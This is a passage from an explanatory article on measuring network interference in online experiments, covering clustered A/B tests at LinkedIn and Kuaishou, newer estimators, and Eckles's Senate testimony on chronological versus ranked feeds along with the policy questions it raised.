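In the running example, the clustered estimate of 4.4 exceeds the user-level estimate of 2 by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. With poor clusters, the gap can be small even when interference is strong. In simulations with 40,000 users, the test almost always detected spillovers one-fifth as large as the direct effect when $\rho$ was 0.4, but when $\rho$ was 0.05, it detected spillovers about as large as the direct effect only 75% of the time.

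Agreement between the tests is weak evidence that interference is absent, because they will also agree if interference occurs through something that friendship clusters don't separate, such as a ranking model trained on all users' data.

Pouget-Abadie and colleagues applied the test to a new feed-ranking algorithm at LinkedIn in August 2016, with 3,000 equal-sized clusters and several million users in each arm. Only 28% of links were inside clusters. Two months after launch, the user-level estimate for engagement was lower than the clustered one (p = 0.048). The same comparison on pre-launch data gave p = 0.68. The lower user-level estimate is consistent with a better feed also benefiting users' connections, but the p-value is borderline, and the team had tested several LinkedIn experiments for interference.

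An analyst can also look for interference without running two tests, using a method developed by Athey, Eckles and Imbens. The analyst selects a set of "focal" users, holds their treatments fixed, and uses re-randomization to check whether their outcomes depend on the treatments given to others. These tests are exact, meaning that the false-alarm rate is correct without a large-sample approximation.

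### Newer experiments and clusterings

In *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, Min, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same changes, meant to encourage users to share videos, in two parallel experiments at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. The experiments differed only in whether they assigned users individually or in clusters. The estimated increase in shares was 7.8% with individual assignment and 26.6% with clustered assignment. The estimated increases in the proportion of users who shared anything were 5.0% and 14.8%, respectively.

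Even the larger figures may be too low. Min and colleagues report that 90% of shares stayed within the same experimental group under clustering, compared with 50% under user-level assignment. But these percentages count only shares between people in the experiment, which covered 2% of Kuaishou's users. Of all shares on the platform, 44.7% stayed within a cluster, so treated users probably still sent more than half of their shares to people outside their cluster, most of whom had the old version.

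Unlike Facebook, Kuaishou limits the size of its clusters. It uses a version of the Louvain algorithm that penalizes large clusters as they form and then splits any that exceed a maximum size. In a city network of 550,000 users, ordinary Louvain put about a fifth of all users in one cluster. The modified version cut the largest cluster to a third of that size, while the share of interactions inside clusters fell only from 55% to 51%. Karrer and colleagues at Facebook also warn about enormous clusters, so the two companies disagree less than it appears.

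LinkedIn's recent clusterings address the narrower question of how a change for viewers affects creators, or how a change for job seekers affects employers. Each cluster is built around a creator and contains viewers who mostly see that creator's posts. But popular creators share viewers. According to *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces*, about 30% of creators' connections to viewers initially crossed between treatment and control. Dropping the creators with the most crossings removed 85% of creators but lowered that share only to 28.7%, because the dropped creators' viewers remained unavailable to the other clusters.

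The newer algorithm removes the worst creators in stages and reassigns their viewers each time. Five rounds reduced crossings to 17.5% and kept 83% of the creators. For job listings, first grouping employers who attract the same applicants reduced crossings from 15.3% to 6.7%. These figures describe the clusters before any experiment. In a job-ranking test that used a differently constructed network, crossings were about 16%.

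### Estimators between the simple and the unbiased extremes

The difference in means can be badly biased, while the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is unbiased under the right exposure model but very noisy. Its weights can still be very large when treatment is assigned by cluster. If 10% of clusters are treated, a user whose neighbourhood spans five clusters has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being treated along with all their friends.

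Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Journey to the Centre of Cluster*, propose averaging only over "interior" users, whose friends are all in their own cluster. These users always share their friends' condition, so they can be weighted equally. But in a Facebook network of 11,586 people, only about 8% were interior users, and they tended to have fewer friends than other users.

To correct for this, Chen and colleagues train a model on the whole network to predict each user's outcome under a full launch. Their estimate of the average outcome if everyone is treated is

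$$\hat\mu(1)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat f_i+\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i\in I}\left(Y_i-\hat f_i\right)$$

where $\hat f_i$ is the prediction for user $i$ and $I$ is the set of $s$ treated interior users. The first term averages the predictions over everyone, and the second corrects them by the average error among users whose friends really were all treated. If the model predicts an average of 10 for the whole population but is 1 too low for the interior users, the estimate is 11.

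In 1,000 simulated experiments per setting, the plain interior average had the lowest variance of the five methods compared. The corrected version had similar variance to the methods without a prediction model but much less bias, so its mean squared error was much lower. It kept this advantage when only 10% of clusters were treated and when friends of friends also had an effect. But Chen and colleagues used a linear prediction model because the simulated outcomes depended linearly on treatments, and the model would not match outcomes on a real platform so closely.

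All these methods require a map of who interacts with whom. Tan, Shirani and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments*, examined an alternative that uses changes over time instead. Causal message passing estimates how average outcomes and other summary statistics in one period depend on the previous period's statistics and on current treatments. It then projects outcomes with everyone treated and with no one treated. This requires several periods of data and a fairly stable pattern of influence.

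Tan and colleagues applied it to two field experiments on a service platform, with about 7,000 and 4,000 treated or control units (for example, drivers). They compared it with a method that used the interaction network and one that ignored interference. The first two methods estimated effects in the same direction for all three metrics in both experiments, and matched on statistical significance in three of the six cases, including both for the main metric. In the first experiment, both showed significant harm on that metric, whereas the method that ignored interference showed a non-significant effect in the opposite direction.

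Tan and colleagues published only the signs and statistical significance of their estimates, so readers can't tell how close the estimates were. The true effects are also unknown, and members of the team helped develop both of the methods that agreed.

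## What can experiments tell us about changing a feed for everyone?

On 9 December 2021, Eckles testified about feed-ranking algorithms to a US Senate subcommittee. Its senior Republican, John Thune, was sponsoring a bill to make large platforms offer a version without personalized ranking. The obvious choice for such a version is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Facebook and Twitter had each tested a chronological feed on some of their users, and Eckles warned the senators that such tests don't show what would happen if every user had one.

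### How people respond to a new feed

The official record of the hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Disrupting Dangerous Algorithms* (2023), includes Eckles's account of how ranking typically works. The platform predicts how likely a viewer is to take various actions on each post, then adds up the predictions with different weights:

$$\text{score}=w_{\text{like}}\hat P(\text{like})+w_{\text{comment}}\hat P(\text{comment})+\dots+w_{\text{hide}}\hat P(\text{hide})$$

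The weight on hiding a post is negative. Some platforms also predict whether the viewer, if asked, would call the post important or informative. Ranking therefore demotes some posts and promotes others, while a chronological feed does neither.

Eckles's main example was a user whose relative posts about fishing and also posts a lot about politics, which the user dislikes. A ranked feed shows most of the fishing posts and few of the political ones. This looks like a "filter bubble", in which ranking hides opposing views. But a chronological feed might show the user so many political posts that they unfollow the relative and then see none. In that case, comparing the two feeds on the first day would suggest that the chronological feed shows the user more of the relative's political posts, when in the long run it shows fewer.

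The same problem affects a leaked Facebook test that gave some users a chronological feed. Those users saw far more spam and other probable "bad" content and hid many more posts, yet they spent more time on Facebook. According to the internal report, some of these effects might reverse later, as users removed friends, left groups or came to expect less of Facebook and visited less often.

Posters also respond to changes in the feed. Politicians, publishers and marketers have tuned what they post, and when, to the ranking that most of their audience has. They would have reason to change what they do if everyone got a chronological feed, but not if only a few viewers did.

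For example, suppose a politician's posts reach 120,000 people under ranking, and the same posts would reach 100,000 in chronological order. In a test, ranking would appear to raise the politician's reach by 20%. But if the whole platform became chronological, the politician's staff might post more often and at busier hours, and reach 130,000 people. Compared with that outcome, ranking would lower the politician's reach by about 8%.

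Eckles had some evidence that organized posters adapt. He and his colleagues had tracked groups that coordinated to push dozens of political hashtags onto Twitter's list of trending topics during India's 2019 general election. That list was little more than a popularity ranking, and he told the senators that its simplicity and transparency helped the groups manipulate it.

### Twitter's long-running experiment

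The best test of the argument is an experiment described in *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2021). When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random group of users on a chronological one. The group included nearly two million daily active accounts, about 1% of the total. The researchers compared the reach of politicians' tweets in this group with their reach among users who had the ranked timeline. Politicians in general reached more people under ranking, and in six of the seven countries studied, the mainstream right gained more than the mainstream left.

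This experiment avoids the problem with the relative who likes fishing, because users had years to adjust whom they followed. It can't measure how posters would adapt, since about 99% of the audience still had the ranked timeline. Huszár and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty, citing the 2017 paper by Eckles, Karrer and Ugander, and wrote that the experiment does not "provide unbiased estimates of causal quantities of interest". Eckles went further in his written statement, saying he would not be surprised if key results disappeared or reversed once an analysis accounted for people's responses.

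This is a conjecture, and Eckles gave no estimate of how much politicians would adapt. He disclosed that he was a consultant to Twitter at the time. His argument is also stronger against the finding that ranking gave politicians an overall advantage than against the finding of a gap between right and left. If all politicians adapted equally well to a chronological Twitter, the overall advantage could vanish while the gap remained. The gap would reverse only if the two sides adapted differently. The experiment still shows whose tweets the ranking favoured, given how politicians were actually posting.

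### A 2026 experiment on X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the same platform more recently, after Twitter became X. They randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more engaged and shifted towards conservative positions on several questions, including the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. The opposite switch had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed users' party identification or their hostility towards the other party.

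According to the researchers, the asymmetry arose because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. This supports Eckles's point that a feed changes the network it draws on. It also means that the effect of a launch can depend on what came before, because removing an algorithm may not undo the effect of introducing it.

Because the participants were a tiny part of X, they can hardly have affected one another. Individual assignment therefore gives a credible estimate of how the feed setting affected one user on X as it was in 2023. It can't establish what would happen if X removed the algorithm for everyone, because the activists would gain fewer new followers and might post differently, and users' friends would share different things.

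### Assigning clusters, authors or countries

Graph cluster randomization, which assigns groups of friends to the same condition, could reduce part of this problem. If a chronological feed leads people to comment less and their friends then post less, much of both effects would occur within the same condition. The design would also capture more of what happens when people stop following each other, although clusters drawn beforehand match the network less well as its links change.

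Clustering does little to reduce interference from a politician whose followers are spread over thousands of clusters. If half of those clusters get a chronological feed, the politician still writes one set of posts for a mixed audience. Both groups see those posts, so any adaptation by the politician cancels out of the comparison. The same is true of changes in a ranking model that learns from everyone's data.

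Instagram faced these questions when it replaced its chronological feed. Stanford HAI (2020) describes the engineer Thomas Dimson as the original author of Instagram's recommender systems. According to Social Media Today, Dimson reported in a talk that users had been missing about 70% of the posts in their chronological feeds, and that all key metrics except the number of searches rose when a small percentage of users got the ranked feed. This kind of test leaves posters' incentives almost unchanged. According to the engineering conference @Scale, Dimson also discussed experiments on authors, tests on whole countries, and tests on "balanced graph partitions", which are equal-sized clusters.

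An author-side experiment assigns the people who post to treatment or control. The platform changes how it distributes some authors' posts, whoever is viewing them, and measures whether those authors post more or differently. The Facebook experiment on comment boxes in the first section used this design to detect that feedback encourages posting. The design is suited to measuring how authors respond, but authors compete for the same places at the top of people's feeds. If the treatment moves some authors' posts up, it moves others' down, and the comparison counts both changes. The result can overstate the effect of a launch, as it did in the food-delivery test when treated customers took the control group's drivers.

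A country-level test gives everyone in some countries the new feed. A national politician's audience then mostly has one version, so a politician in a country with the new feed has a reason to adapt to it, and the effect of adapting shows up in the group that has that feed. This is the only design discussed here that could directly test Eckles's conjecture about politicians. But the sample is very small, because there are only about 200 countries. A single election can also change political posting more than any feed does, and adaptation may take months. People who post to a worldwide audience would still be reaching users on both versions.

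### Should the law require an unranked feed?

Eckles told the senators that making comprehensive recommendations was beyond his expertise, but he drew several conclusions from the evidence. He said policymakers should not presume that requiring or promoting largely unfiltered chronological feeds will be beneficial. Such feeds might substantially increase spam and misinformation without a corresponding improvement for users. He also thought clear evidence was lacking on whether ranking benefits or harms society overall.

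He also doubted that publishing a ranking algorithm would reveal much, since the full system can have billions of parameters. He suggested asking companies how much weight they put on predicted clicks and reshares compared with survey answers and signs of regret. In his written answers to Senator Kyrsten Sinema, he advised against making platforms liable for content that their algorithms "amplify", because amplification is hard to define. To improve the evidence, he wanted Congress to protect outside researchers who collect public posts or set up test accounts, and to clarify how platforms can share data without breaking privacy law. Commenting on Senator Deb Fischer's bill against deceptive interfaces, he urged that the law keep allowing A/B tests.

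Senator John Thune's Filter Bubble Transparency Act would require large platforms to tell users that an algorithm selects their content and to let them view content without that selection. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce it and could seek civil penalties for knowing violations. Thune introduced the bill in 2019. The Senate passed it in July 2024 as part of a children's online safety package, according to Thune's office (2024). The vote on the package was 91–3, according to EDUCAUSE's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act*, but the bill did not become law.

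On 5 August 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the bill again, this time as part of the Kids Online Safety Act (Office of Senator John Thune, *Thune's Big Tech Algorithm Transparency Bill Unanimously Approved by Committee*, 2026). The House had passed its own version of that act in June, according to Campbell's *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee* (2026). The committee vote sent the Senate version to the floor, but Hagen notes in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) that the two chambers still had to settle their differences.

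Much of the case for the bill doesn't depend on what a chronological feed would do to society. Thune argued at the hearing that most people never consciously decided to let an algorithm choose for them, and that they should be able to opt out. Someone can accept this as a matter of consumer choice even if the unranked feed has more spam. Eckles himself allowed that requiring platforms to offer a choice of feeds might benefit some consumers and make it easier for outsiders to study the algorithms.

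The bill requires platforms to offer a chronological feed as an option, not to give it to everyone. If few people choose it, posters will have little reason to adapt, and tests on individual users will be a fairly good guide to what happens to those who switch, though people who choose to switch may differ from those assigned to do so. Eckles's objection applies most strongly to a universal mandate, or to claims that chronological feeds would reduce polarization across a whole country. He also pointed out that TikTok and YouTube have no obvious unranked version to offer.

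### Which averages can guide a policy?

The global ATE compares only treating everyone with treating no one, so it is not enough when some users have one feed and some the other. Researchers often report average outcomes by the number of treated neighbours instead, and then draw conclusions about how many people to treat. In *Policy relevance of causal quantities in networks* (revised March 2026), Loomba and Eckles show that these conclusions often don't follow, even when the exposure model is exactly right.

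In their example, a person's outcome depends only on whether none, one, or at least two of their neighbours get the treatment, and the average outcome is highest with one. But in many networks, it is impossible to give everyone exactly one treated neighbour. Among three mutual friends, for instance, treating one person leaves that person with no treated neighbour, and treating two leaves the third person with two.

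The averages may not even help in choosing between simple random policies. Loomba and Eckles use a network of five people in which two people have three neighbours each and three people have two. Suppose that outcomes are zero except for some people with exactly one treated neighbour. In one case, only the people with three neighbours benefit, by 3 each. In the other, only the people with two neighbours benefit, by 2 each. Either way, the average outcome at one treated neighbour is 6/5 = 1.2. (The amounts are invented for illustration.)

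| Who benefits | Average at 0, 1 and 2+ treated neighbours | Average if each person has a 1/3 chance of treatment | Average if each person has a 1/2 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with three neighbours | 0, 1.2, 0 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| People with two neighbours | 0, 1.2, 0 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The averages by number of treated neighbours are identical in the two cases, but the best policy is to treat a third of people in the first case and half in the second. If each person has a one-in-two chance of treatment, someone with two neighbours has exactly one treated neighbour 50% of the time, and someone with three neighbours 37.5% of the time. The averages leave out who benefits, which determines how often the benefit occurs.

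The last two columns show the expected average outcome, the estimand that Loomba and Eckles recommend. It is the average outcome across the whole population, averaged again over all the assignments a policy might produce. The global ATE is a special case, the difference between the expected average outcome when everyone is treated and when no one is. A decision-maker who wants the highest average outcome needs only the expected average outcome to choose among policies, even when treatment has a known cost. But a regulator who worries mainly about harm to a small group, such as teenagers, would need to look at that group separately.

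The difference matters in real data too. Loomba and Eckles reanalysed a field experiment on decisions to buy insurance. The average purchase rates among people with different numbers of treated neighbours left wide bounds on how many people would buy insurance if a given share of the population got the treatment.

### Predicting one policy from an experiment on another

An experiment that treats half of the users shows directly what average outcome to expect from treating half. To learn about treating 60%, or everyone, the analyst has to extrapolate. Loomba and Eckles developed a method for this in *Off-policy causal estimation in networks*, dated September 2026.

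The method gives more weight to users whose relevant treatments are more likely under the new policy than in the experiment. Suppose a user's outcome depends on the treatments of four people, and the experiment treated three of them. Under a 60% policy, a person is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely to be treated as in the experiment, and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as likely to be untreated. The user's outcome gets a weight of 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.8, or about 1.38. The average of these weighted outcomes is an unbiased estimate for the 60% policy if the analyst has correctly identified whose treatments matter.

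The weights become extremely uneven when many people's treatments affect each user's outcome or when the new policy is very different from the experiment. An analyst can limit this by also assuming that the effects of different people's treatments add up. The weight in the example is then 1.4 instead of 1.38, but the weights are much less uneven in other cases. The table applies Loomba and Eckles's formulas to an experiment that treats half of the users. With a weight variance of 11, the estimate needs roughly 12 times as many users for the same precision.

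| People whose treatments matter | New policy | Weight variance, any combination of effects | Weight variance, effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 60% treated | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 11 | Everyone treated | 2,047 | 11 |
| 101 | 60% treated | 51.5 | 4.0 |
| 101 | Everyone treated | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 101 |

In the running example, effects add up: a user gains 2 from being treated, plus 3 times the share of their friends who are treated. The method could therefore recover the global ATE of 5 from an ordinary A/B test without clusters. But it relies on the assumption that effects add up, and if that is wrong, the estimate can be badly wrong.

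Loomba and Eckles simulate a network of 1,000 people in which the average outcome rises from 2 when no one is treated to 4 when half are, then falls back to 2 when everyone is. The average barely changes around 50%, so a method that assumes additive effects predicts that treating everyone would leave it at 4, when it would fall to 2. The method without that assumption is right on average, but its estimates become unstable as the new policy moves away from 50%.

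A small holdout group is a particularly poor basis for this kind of extrapolation. If only 1% of users have a chronological feed and the analyst wants to predict what happens when everyone does, the weight variance for 11 people with additive effects is 1,089 instead of 11. The method also currently requires independent assignment, although Loomba and Eckles expect it can extend to clusters. The variance of the final estimate generally can't be calculated from one experiment, so they derive upper bounds, which can be wide.

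A single experiment still can't measure how posters would adapt, because how a politician posts depends on the feeds of the whole audience. Each user's treatment then affects every other user, and the experiment shows results for only one overall share of treated users. Loomba and Eckles point to a study of a job-placement programme that varied this share. Researchers offered help to different proportions of job seekers in different labour markets, to see whether it reduced other people's chances of finding work. A platform could similarly give a chronological feed to 10% of users in some countries and 90% in others, and see how the results change when more of a poster's audience has that feed.
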